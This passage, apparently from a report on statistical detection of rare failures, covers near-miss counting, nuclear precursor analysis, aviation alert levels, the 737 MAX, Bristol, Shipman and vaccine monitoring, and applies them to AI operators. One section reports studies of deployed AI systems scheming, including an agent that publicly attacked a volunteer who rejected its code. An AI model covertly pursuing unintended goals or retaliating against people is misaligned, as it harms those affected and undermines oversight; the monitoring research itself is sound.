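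The gain in the exact minimum is smaller, from 11 months to 2.2. A series with ten times as many events has ten times as many chances to produce a misleading cluster, so the operator needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms at one in 120 months. Even so, about one extra serious incident would happen before the alarm, instead of five or six.

This gain depends on the rates of near misses and serious incidents rising together. Suppose instead that only some near misses share a cause with serious incidents, and that this cause becomes twice as common while all other near misses stay as frequent as before.

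| Share of near misses with the same cause | Near misses a month after the change | Shortest possible average delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2.2 months |
| Half | 7.5 | 5.8 months |
| Three in ten | 6.5 | 11 months |
| One in ten | 5.5 | 37 months |

If only three in ten near misses share a cause with the serious incidents, counting near misses detects a rising rate of serious incidents no faster than counting the serious incidents themselves. A rise in unrelated near misses can also set off an alarm when the risk of severe harm has not changed.

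### The accident pyramid and its critics

The idea that small accidents foreshadow large ones goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a pyramid. Heinrich argued that accidents at all three levels came from the same unsafe acts and conditions, and that how badly someone was hurt depended largely on luck. If he was right, a rise in minor injuries and accidents without injury is a warning that major injuries may rise too.

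The shape of the pyramid does not support that argument, because almost any collection of accidents has more minor ones than major ones, whether or not the two kinds share causes. Later researchers could not check Heinrich's figures because the insurance files behind them were no longer available.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, is a counterexample. Managers had treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the site was safe, but injuries such as slips, falls and cuts have little to do with the risk of a tower overfilling.

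A higher count of minor incidents can even go with a lower risk of serious ones. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that large US airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger death. That comparison rests on few airlines and very few fatal crashes. Diligent reporting may explain it, since airlines that record all their small problems may also be better at fixing them. If so, a rising count of minor incidents could mean that safety is improving.

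Heinrich's argument is more convincing within a single type of failure. If an AI agent tries to delete a customer's live database and a confirmation prompt stops it, the event shares every step but the last with a serious incident. A chatbot's rude reply has much less in common with dangerous medical advice. An operator should therefore define near misses by the safeguard that prevented the harm, and not just collect complaints about less severe failures.

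### Checking that a precursor predicts severe harm

The easiest check is to review past serious incidents. For each one, staff identify what went wrong and ask whether the same failure would have met the near-miss definition if the last safeguard had held. If only three of 12 would have met it, the near-miss count will not show a rise in most kinds of serious incident.

Even if every serious incident came within a month of a near miss, that timing alone would be weak evidence that near misses predict serious incidents. At five near misses a month, more than 99% of 30-day periods contain at least one, so almost any date picked at random would also fall within a month of a near miss.

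A stronger check is whether periods, products or versions with more near misses also have more serious incidents for the same exposure. This check requires many serious incidents, but near misses are used because serious incidents are scarce. Suppose near misses and the true rate of serious incidents both double from one period to the next. If the two periods have 16 serious incidents in total, which would take the example system nearly two years to accumulate, the two-period test would detect the doubling only about a third of the time.

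A single operator therefore can't establish the link between near misses and serious incidents from its own record in time to use it. It can instead pool data with other operators or rely on what it understands about how the failures happen. Until the link is better established, a near-miss alarm is a good reason to start an inquiry but a weaker reason to suspend a service.

### How the US nuclear regulator weighs near misses

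Core damage in nuclear reactors is far too rare to count, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its understanding of how failures happen to calculate how close each event came to damaging a core. An expert committee recommended using operating records this way in 1978. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

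NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Power plants have to report certain failures, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened. They then use one of two measures:

- If something disturbed the plant's operation, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event.
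- If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted.

The calculation follows the chain of further failures that would have led to core damage. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that the calculation uses the ordinary probability of each failure that did not happen. For a failure that did happen, it uses the probability that nobody would have recovered from it in time. As an invented example, suppose a plant loses outside power, the crew would fail to restore it in time in one case in ten, and the backup supplies would all fail in one case in 5,000. The probability of core damage is then 1/10 × 1/5,000, or 2 in 100,000.

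Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, they may find that it would not have worked at any time since the last successful test. If a second generator was out for maintenance for five of those days, the plant was much less protected on those days than it would have been with only one generator unavailable.

An event counts as a precursor if the calculated probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The precursor threshold can be higher at some plants for events that disturb operation. In 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor. The calculated probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million for such events, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

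As of July 2024, the latest significant precursor on the NRC's list is from 2002, when inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant found cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel's lid. The plant also had defects in its emergency cooling. These problems raised the probability of core damage by an estimated 6 in 1,000, but a count of accidents would not have included them.

### What the nuclear trend tests can detect

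The NRC tests whether the yearly rate of precursors has changed, and reports a trend if the p-value is 0.05 or less. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years in the programme's history. The p-value was 0.6, so the NRC reported no trend. It takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that the plants' risk management is effective.

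That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Under the Poisson model, with about seven precursors a year, the test would detect a steady doubling of the rate over the decade only about half the time. It can rule out a very large rise but not a moderate one.

The report notes a possible exception. Emergency diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the latest three years, which equals the highest three-year total in the programme's history, but the ten-year trend test for these failures gave a p-value of 0.2. A test for a steady trend over ten years responds slowly to a recent jump, much as a long rolling average does.

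The count of 16 may also overstate the change. A record three-year period stands out only because someone has compared it with every other period. One fault can also count more than once: at the Susquehanna plant in 2024, a failed part in one generator counted as two precursors because it affected both reactors.

The regulator also adds up the risk from all precursors in an index, which gives more weight to events that came closer to core damage. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk. If those two are about equally large, the index varies by chance as much as a count of five events would. Near misses are useful because they are numerous, and weighting them heavily by severity loses much of that advantage. It makes sense to chart the plain count to detect changes and to use the weights to decide which events to investigate first.

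An AI operator could estimate similar weights from how often the remaining safeguards fail. Suppose an agent tries to delete live data and a confirmation prompt stops it. If users approve such requests by mistake one time in 20, and backups fail one time in ten, the weight is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.005. A hundred such events a month would imply 0.5 serious incidents a month. If the actual number is much higher, the operator will know the weights are wrong.

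The most likely error is treating the safeguards as independent, since a user who approves requests without reading them may also neglect backups. The NRC uses detailed models of individual plants, but few AI operators have measured how often each of their safeguards fails.

### Close encounters near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes an unusually long record of near misses in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

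Between October 2021 and December 2024, 944,179 commercial flights arrived at or departed from the airport. The table shows how often one of these flights came close to a helicopter. The first row includes the events counted in the two lower rows.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
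| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because pilots near the airport often relied on sight to stay apart and the radar data do not show when they were doing so. The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss as routine, and all of them happened while the airliner was arriving, as in the collision.

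No single organisation had both the full data and a process for acting on them.

| Organisation | What it had | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), air traffic branch | Radar tracks, automated risk reports, reports from pilots and controllers | It had not used radar tracks to count close encounters, and reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule |
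| Data-sharing programme for the aviation industry | Distances between aircraft and collision-avoidance alerts | It did not actively monitor distances near the airport |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the jet | Its own pilots' reports and alerts | It had no access to the radar data on distances |
| US Army | Its own near-miss reports, none of them from the airport area | It did not take part in the sharing programme or request FAA data |

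An automated FAA system for identifying risky encounters generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Reviewers judged the risk of collision case by case, and one official acknowledged that they could reach different conclusions.

One widely used precursor was misleading. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Flights near the airport had 13.9 such instructions per 10,000, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which made the airport look safer than average. The system does not issue these instructions below 900 feet during descent, because too many would be unnecessary, so the rate did not measure danger at the height where the collision happened.

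A better statistical test for a rising rate might not have helped. The NTSB gives averages and does not report that close encounters were increasing. An analyst who estimated the baseline from this record would have treated 390 encounters a month as normal, and a CUSUM might not have raised an alarm before the collision. A CUSUM detects changes from the baseline, so it cannot show that the baseline itself is too dangerous. Showing that requires an absolute limit or a comparison with other airports. The NTSB found that there was no standard definition of "too close" for such comparisons, and recommended that the FAA create one and publish a database of close encounters.

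Local controllers also knew of the danger. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later proposed marking danger spots on pilots' charts, but the FAA rejected this because its chart standards reserved such markings for ground movements. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the failure to review available data and to act on recommendations.

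### Reports of scheming by deployed AI systems

Few AI developers publish near misses, so outside researchers have looked for them on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction, because it might be an early sign of more serious behaviour.

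The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A language model screened out all but 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to favor ordinary error as the explanation when the cause was unclear. After the researchers removed duplicates and experiments, 698 incidents from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 had scores of at least 5.

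The count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The researchers compared this with two other series to see whether people were simply posting more:

- Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449.
- Posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479.

A Mann-Whitney test compared every day in the first month with every day in the last. Each period had 32 days, which makes 1,024 pairs. The test statistic was 1,017, so the later day had more incidents in about 99% of pairs (p = 5.2 × 10^-12). Incidents per screened post also rose, by a factor of 2.9.

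Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for the rise, but a significance test cannot show whether the systems became more likely to misbehave or people used them more. The data do not show this either, because the researchers do not know how many hours people spent using AI agents in either month. The midpoints of the two periods are 120 days apart. If the risk per hour had stayed the same, use would have had to double every 52 days to produce the whole rise, or every 77 days to produce the 2.9-fold rise per screened post.

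The comparison series only partly correct for changes in reporting. Users may have become better at recognising scheming or more willing to post screenshots of it, which would raise the share of posts with good evidence. The count is also sensitive to the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.70). That supports the scoring as a whole, but the set is too small to give much evidence about errors close to the cut-off.

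None of the 698 incidents was catastrophic, so the data cannot show how often such behaviour would lead to catastrophe. In the most serious one, which scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. The case is good evidence that deployed agents can do this, whether or not such incidents are becoming more common.

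Later figures come from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. Greater use or wider publicity could explain this jump too. The Hugging Face breach also happened in July and may have made people more willing to report what their own agents had done.

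The July figure also doesn't fit a steady climb. If the Observatory counts incidents as the paper did, the count fell by about half from the 319 incidents of February and March by June, then returned to roughly that level in July. If July was a record, the two counts probably follow different rules, and joining them into one series would be a mistake.

### Forecasting rare failures from test outputs

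A developer can also look for early evidence before anyone uses a system. Counting bad answers in a test of a few thousand prompts usually misses failures that occur once in millions. But a prompt that gave a safe answer may still have had a small chance of giving a harmful one, and a developer can measure that chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and uses the highest values in a test to forecast the even higher values that will appear among many more prompts.

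The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail follows a simple curve even when the rest does not. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The developer fits a line to the highest-scoring test prompts and extends it to higher scores.

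Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. Ten have at least a 0.001% chance of a harmful answer, and one has at least a 0.1% chance. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, moving from the first threshold to the second makes qualifying prompts ten times rarer and reduces -ln p from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 60% of its earlier value. If the trend is a straight line on a log-log plot, each further tenfold step reduces -ln p to 60% of its previous value.

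| Share of prompts | -ln p | Chance of a harmful answer is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | 22% |

A test that would almost certainly have produced no harmful answer still implies that about five prompts in five million have at least a 22% chance of producing one.

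The paper tested such forecasts against larger sets of prompts, up to about a thousand times as many as in the original test. One task was to predict what share of prompts would exceed a given probability when the original test was expected to contain less than one such prompt. The paper reports that the forecasts were effective in every setting it tried. A rival method, which assumed log-normally distributed probabilities, did much worse. It underestimated the most extreme values only moderately, but this made its estimates of how often they occur far too low. Forecasts can therefore depend heavily on the shape assumed for the unobserved tail.

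These forecasts could help with monitoring because they don't depend on incidents occurring or being reported. A developer can run the same prompts on every new version and compare the forecasts before release. If the forecast for harmful answers rises sharply, the developer has a reason to delay the release or to start with a very small share of traffic.

The method's limits matter more after release. The test prompts have to resemble what users will ask, and the distribution of prompts changes when users discover a new way around the safeguards. The developer also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance. Some of the tests measured the probability of revealing keywords instead of complete answers, because any one complete answer is very improbable. A harmful answer also leads to a serious incident only if someone acts on it.

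Forecasts can also be too imprecise to detect small changes. A forecast that can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction can't show that the incident rate has tripled. Errors may partly cancel when a developer compares two versions of a system on the same prompts, but the developer would have to check this by repeating the comparison on several samples of prompts and measuring how much the ratio between the two forecasts varies.

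## Alarm rules in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have written alarm rules for rare failures, and records show how well some of these rules work.

| Rule | What it counts | Period | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation alert levels | Any chosen safety indicator, such as a fleet's serious incidents per 1,000 flight hours | Each month or year, compared with the preceding period | A value one, two or three standard deviations above the earlier mean |
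| US nuclear performance index | Failures and downtime of safety equipment | Latest 12 quarters | An estimated rise of more than one in a million a year in the risk of core damage |
| Sequential tests of surgeons and doctors | Deaths, compared with the number expected | From the start of monitoring | Accumulated evidence passes a limit |
| Weekly vaccine monitoring | Specified illnesses after vaccination | From the vaccine's introduction | Accumulated evidence passes a limit |

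### Aviation alert levels

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) explains how an airline or national authority can set a trigger, a level of a safety indicator that starts an evaluation or a remedial action. To set it, the analyst adds the indicator's mean and standard deviation over the preceding period. The manual's example chart has lines at one and two standard deviations above the mean. An ICAO worksheet, *Alert levels calculation*, adds a third line at three standard deviations.

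The worksheet uses accident rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 for the years 2012 to 2015. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels for 2016 are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

Those limits are much too tight if accidents are rare. Suppose the rates are per million departures and the country has two million departures a year. The four years then had seven, five, seven and five accidents. A Poisson count with a mean of six has a standard deviation of 2.4, but these four counts happen to have a standard deviation of only 1. The table shows how often the count would exceed each level by chance if the true average stayed at six.

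| Alert level | Accidents in a year that exceed it | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 8 or more | 26% |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 9 or more | 15% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 10 or more | 8% |

Data that follow a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation would exceed the third level about once in 740 years, compared with about once in 12 years here.

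Monthly counts can be too small to separate the three alarm levels. A table from TCAA, Tanzania's civil aviation authority, applies the levels to one fleet's monthly rate of serious incidents and resets them every one or two years. At the baseline rate of the example system, the levels would be 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 incidents a month. Since counts are whole numbers, two incidents pass both the first and the second level, so the first two alarms always occur together. The third level takes three incidents, which gives a false alarm every 70 months and an average delay of 5.2 months after the rate triples.

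Those figures hold only if the operator knows the baseline. Limits set from one year of data can be too low or too high by chance. After a year with three incidents in separate months, two incidents in a month would pass the third level, and false alarms would come every 11 months on average. After a year with nine incidents, three of them in the same month, the third level could require four, and the average delay would then be 15 months. About one year in seven has three incidents or fewer, and about one in seven has nine or more.

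The reset can also hide a real rise. If the rate triples and nobody acts for a year, the new mean is about 1.5 incidents a month and the third level requires six in one month. At the tripled rate that happens about once in 19 years, so the higher rate would rarely trigger that level. An operator can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline until someone has explained the rise.

ICAO acknowledges that volatile data lead to more generous limits, and that triggers work best when data are ample. It considers triggers best suited to purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and arguably less relevant where people interact with the technology. It does not require a trigger for every indicator. It also stresses that a trigger is meant to draw decision-makers' attention and is not in itself a sign of failure. Drawing attention is a reasonable use for the first two levels, but a trigger designed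 for that is a poor basis for suspending a service.

### Multi-year averages of accident rates

Published accident statistics usually compare the latest year with an average of several years. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 2024, compared with one in 2023 and a five-year average of five. If the true average is five, about 24% of years will have seven or more, so neither the jump from 2023 nor the excess over the average shows that flying became more dangerous.

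The five-year average reduces the effect of a single unusually good or bad year, but it is slow to show a change. If fatal accidents doubled from five a year to ten, the average would rise only to six after the first year. At an unchanged rate of five a year, a five-year total of 30 or more would occur 18% of the time, while ten or more accidents in a single year would occur 3% of the time. The single year is better evidence of a sudden rise because the five-year total includes four years from before the rise.

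Another weakness of ICAO's chart of alert levels is that it shows the yearly number of fatal accidents from 1950 to 2014 without adjusting for the large growth in air traffic.

### The 737 MAX after one crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The flight recorder showed that automatic control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. MCAS was new to the 737 MAX, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

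A chart of crashes would have been little help after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, because one crash cannot show a trend. The MAX had made about 500,000 flights by March 2019. Earlier 737 models had about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, and even at that rate the MAX had about a 10% chance of at least one fatal accident over those flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore had to estimate the danger from what it knew about the cause.

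On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for responding to the fault. Its engineers then used a standard risk model, which combines the number of future flights, the chance that the fault occurs and the chance that it leads to an accident. In their analysis of 3 December, they forecast about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the software, even assuming that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly.

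The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. The forecast became public at a congressional hearing that December.

Most of the predicted accidents lay decades ahead, so the forecast was a weaker case for immediate grounding than it sounds. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the 15 predicted accidents would amount to about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Only about 300 aircraft were in service during the 132 days between the two crashes. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that period was about 1%. An official who trusted the model could have thought the risk low enough to wait a few months for new software.

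The assumption about pilots was the weak point. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had developed the same fault with a different crew, who landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. By December, investigators knew of two crews that had faced the fault, and one had lost control. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance that at least one of the two would fail was only 2%. Neither crew had received the new instructions, so later crews might do better, but nobody had shown that the instructions would cut the failure rate from around one half to one in 100. If half of all crews had failed, the same arithmetic would have put the chance of a second crash in those 132 days at about 44%.

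A causal estimate can justify action after a single event, which a chart of incident rates cannot do. But it can also give false reassurance if the result depends on one uncertain assumption. The FAA could have recalculated the risk using several rates of pilot failure, and checked whether keeping the aircraft in service was still acceptable at the highest plausible rate.

### The US nuclear performance index

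Nuclear plants have pumps, valves and emergency generators that rarely run except in tests but have to work in an emergency. The NRC monitors this equipment with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, which estimates how much the equipment's recent failures and downtime have raised the yearly probability of core damage. The index replaced an older set of indicators that recorded mainly how long equipment was out of service. In 2006 inspectors began checking whether plants calculated the index correctly, following the NRC's *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Verification* (2006).

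Each of six systems at a plant has its own index. A rise in the yearly probability of core damage of up to one in a million is rated green, which means normal performance. Above that, the system is white and may receive extra inspections. Above one in 100,000 it is yellow. The part of the index that covers failures is the sum, over all monitored components, of

B × (current failure probability - baseline failure probability)

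where B measures how strongly the component's reliability affects the risk of core damage. The current probability comes from the latest 12 quarters, combined with a starting assumption based on industry data:

current failure probability = (failures + a)/(tests + a + b)

For an emergency generator that fails to start, NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* gives a baseline of 0.5% per attempt, with a = 0.492 and b = 97.9. Suppose a plant's generators have 72 test starts in three years and B is 3 in 10,000 a year. With no failures, the estimate is 0.29% and the index is below zero. With one failure, the estimate is 0.88%, which is 0.38 percentage points above the baseline. Multiplying this difference by B gives an index of 1.1 in a million, so one failure turns the system white.

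At the baseline failure rate, 30% of plants like this one would have at least one failure in 72 starts and so look degraded by chance alone. The NRC found that this problem was common in its trial at 20 reactors, where an estimated 17% to 24% of systems had at least one type of failure that could turn them white if it happened just once.

To fix this, the NRC capped the contribution of the most serious failure at 0.5 in a million, so that one failure could not turn a system white by itself. The cap does not apply to the higher threshold for yellow. It would have the following effect on the generators above.

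| Failures needed for a white rating | Chance in three years at the baseline failure probability | Chance in three years if that probability triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cap) | 30% | 66% |
| 2 (with the cap) | 5% | 29% |

The cap removes most false alarms, but the index then misses a tripled failure probability more than two thirds of the time, even after three full years at the higher level. Data from the trial suggest that such misses also happen in practice. At the Salem 1 reactor, emergency generators failed four times in the third quarter of 2002. Without the cap, the index was 2.8 in a million, which is rated white, but the cap lowered the rating to green. A separate NRC assessment rated one of those failures white.

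### False positives, false negatives and slow response

The starting assumption in the formula is a compromise. The NRC compared three ways to estimate current reliability. Using only the plant's own recent failures gave a noisy estimate and too many false alarms. Starting from a narrow distribution of industry performance missed too many problems, because it took many failures to move the estimate. The chosen method starts from the industry mean but gives it little weight. The NRC found that this method balanced the two errors best, but acknowledged that it still often gave false indications.

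Some systems had the opposite problem and could stay green despite many failures, because if a plant has several backup pumps, the failure of one hardly affects the calculated risk. The NRC therefore added a second rule, which turns a system white when one type of component has too many failures in three years, whatever the calculated risk. It set the limits so that a normally performing system would exceed them at most 1% of the time and at most 5% of alarms would be false.

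The resulting limit is about 4.65 times the expected number of failures, plus 4.2. If a group of components is expected to have one failure in three years, the limit is nine. By the Poisson formula, the group would reach nine failures in a three-year period only 7% of the time if its failure rate rose fivefold, and 67% of the time if it rose tenfold.

The limit is so high because failure rates differ between plants. The NRC treated any rate up to five times the industry mean as normal, and only 30 of the 2,388 rates in its data were higher. An operator who compares many AI products with a single average would face the same problem, because a limit high enough to allow for normal differences between products is too high to detect a moderate rise in one of them. Comparing each product with its own past avoids this but requires enough data on each product.

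The NRC also considered a faster rule that would raise an alarm at four failures within two consecutive quarters, so that it could catch problems early instead of waiting up to three years. Systems in the trial had at most about 0.4 expected failures in six months, and at that rate four or more would occur in fewer than one six-month period in 1,000. If that rate rose tenfold, 57% of six-month periods would have four or more failures, compared with only 14% if it rose fivefold. The NRC left the rule as an option and made no recommendation. The rule complements a long window well because it responds quickly to very large increases and adds few false alarms.

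An outdated baseline was another source of error. The industry's draft failure rates were supposed to describe the years 1995 to 1997, but the NRC found that they came from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when equipment failed more often. At those rates, the trial plants would have had 177 failures over three years, compared with 84 at the NRC's replacement rates. The plants actually had 72, so failures could have more than doubled without exceeding the industry's baseline.

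The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes a different way to set limits, which the regulator uses for several simpler indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. The NRC collected each plant's worst value and set the limit so that about 95% of plants would be green. It decided against using the mean plus two standard deviations because poor performers would raise the limit.

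Suppose 95 plants have one event each and five have 20 each. The mean plus two standard deviations is about ten. If the five worst plants double their events to 40 each, that limit rises to about 20, while a limit based on the best 95% of plants doesn't change. ICAO's alert levels have the weakness that the NRC avoided, because a few very bad months in one period raise the limit for the next.

When the NRC tested its original indicators against its earlier judgements of 17 reactors, the indicators generally separated superior plants from poor ones, but were less effective at distinguishing average ones. Some poorly rated plants had design problems that no indicator measured. The NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators, and relies on inspections to cover what the indicators miss.

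Davis-Besse, the plant with the damaged reactor lid described in the previous section, is an example. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, notes that at a public meeting in April 2002 the NRC rated the plant's performance over the preceding year among the best in the country. The new index did not exist yet, but it probably would not have helped, because it leaves out passive parts such as pipes, and problems that routine tests cannot reveal.

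### Heart surgery in Bristol

A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003) when a statistical test could have raised an alarm.

Like a CUSUM, the test adds up evidence one patient at a time, but it does not reset to zero. It stops when the total reaches an upper limit, which triggers an alarm, or a lower limit, which indicates acceptable performance. For a 1% chance of each kind of error, the limits are about 4.6 and -4.6.

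The test also adjusts for how ill each patient was. If p is a patient's expected risk of death and the test is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, then a death adds ln 2 - ln(1 + p) to the total and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). At an expected risk of 10%, a death adds 0.60 and a survival subtracts 0.10. At 50%, a death adds 0.29 and a survival subtracts 0.41. Surgeons are therefore not penalised for accepting the most difficult cases, provided the expected risks are right.

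Suppose every operation has an expected 10% risk of death, but 20% of patients die. The total then rises by 0.043 per operation on average, so an alarm takes about 106 operations, or about two years at 50 operations a year. By then, about 21 patients have died instead of the expected 11.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. The register provided the death rates at other hospitals, which were needed to estimate how many deaths to expect. An alarm then could have prevented many deaths, because the operations continued until 1995. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, had already begun raising concerns around 1990, but a formal alarm might have been harder to dismiss.

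### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients. A public inquiry identified 215 victims between 1975 and 1998. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the same test to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group.

With the right data, the alarm would have come 13 years before the last murder. Without them, it would have come only about a year before. That 12-year gap is larger than any difference between the statistical methods discussed so far. An AI operator may therefore gain more from finding a good comparison, such as another version of the model serving similar users, than from choosing a better chart.

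These analyses were retrospective, so the researchers already knew whom to examine. Real monitoring would have had to test every doctor in the country. In *Following Shipman*, Paul Aylin and colleagues (2003) used CUSUM charts to track deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in England. Shipman's chart crossed the alarm limit, but so did the charts of several other doctors.

There was no reason to think that the other doctors were murderers. Doctors' death rates differ more than the Poisson model predicts, because some doctors have many frail patients. Aylin and colleagues widened the limits to allow for this extra variation, but they lacked data on some of its causes. A later investigation of doctors with high death rates traced the excess deaths to patients who lived in nursing homes.

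False alarms of this kind are a serious problem when real cases are extremely rare. Suppose a chart has a 1% chance of falsely flagging a doctor over several years. If a group of 30,000 doctors included one murderer like Harold Shipman, the chart would flag about 300 innocent doctors as well. An alarm could justify checking a doctor's records confidentially, but it would be very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

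The record also depended partly on the person it was meant to monitor. Shipman signed many of his victims' death certificates himself and gave false causes, though he could not hide that the patients had died. An AI developer that decides which of its own incidents count as serious has a similar conflict of interest. Outsiders can check its count more easily if it is based on events that other organisations also record, such as deaths or insurance claims.

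### Weekly vaccine monitoring

Clinical trials of a vaccine are too small to reveal rare side effects, so health agencies keep monitoring the vaccine after approving it. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink combines electronic medical records from several large healthcare organisations. Every week, analysts can count how many vaccinated people had a particular illness within a set period after the injection and compare that count with the number expected from past rates.

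Martin Kulldorff and colleagues designed the *maximised sequential probability ratio test* for this purpose and published it in 2011. It uses the generalised likelihood ratio from the section on change-point methods, so analysts do not have to choose the size of the increase in advance. The starting date is fixed at the vaccine's introduction. Analysts decide beforehand when to stop, for example when ten cases would have been expected. They then choose a limit that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often they look. For ten expected cases, that limit is about 3.47.

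If the test started when the example system launched, with 0.5 incidents expected a month, it would run for 20 months. It would raise an alarm at three incidents within 24 days of launch, four within 45 days, six within about three months or ten within seven and a half months. If the incident rate were three times the expected rate from the first day, the simple delay formula gives an alarm after about five months.

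The test is much worse at detecting a later change. Suppose the system runs normally for a year and the rate then triples. By month 20, it would have had about 18 incidents on average, but an alarm at that point requires 20. The test counts all 20 months together, so the normal first year partly masks the increase in the last eight months. The test therefore suits the launch of a new version whose risk may be higher from the start. If the change could come at any time, a CUSUM is a better choice.

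The test helped identify a side effect of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Weekly monitoring found more seizures than expected among children who received it. Researchers then compared these children with others who had received the chickenpox vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as separate injections on the same day. The combined vaccine roughly doubled the risk of a fever-related seizure seven to ten days later, adding about one seizure per 2,300 doses. In February 2008, the committee that advises the US government on vaccination withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine.

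Sequential monitoring succeeded here, but the side effect was fairly common, with an expected 43 or so extra seizures per 100,000 doses. If it had occurred once in a million doses, 100,000 doses would have produced 0.1 extra cases on average, and no test could have found it that quickly.

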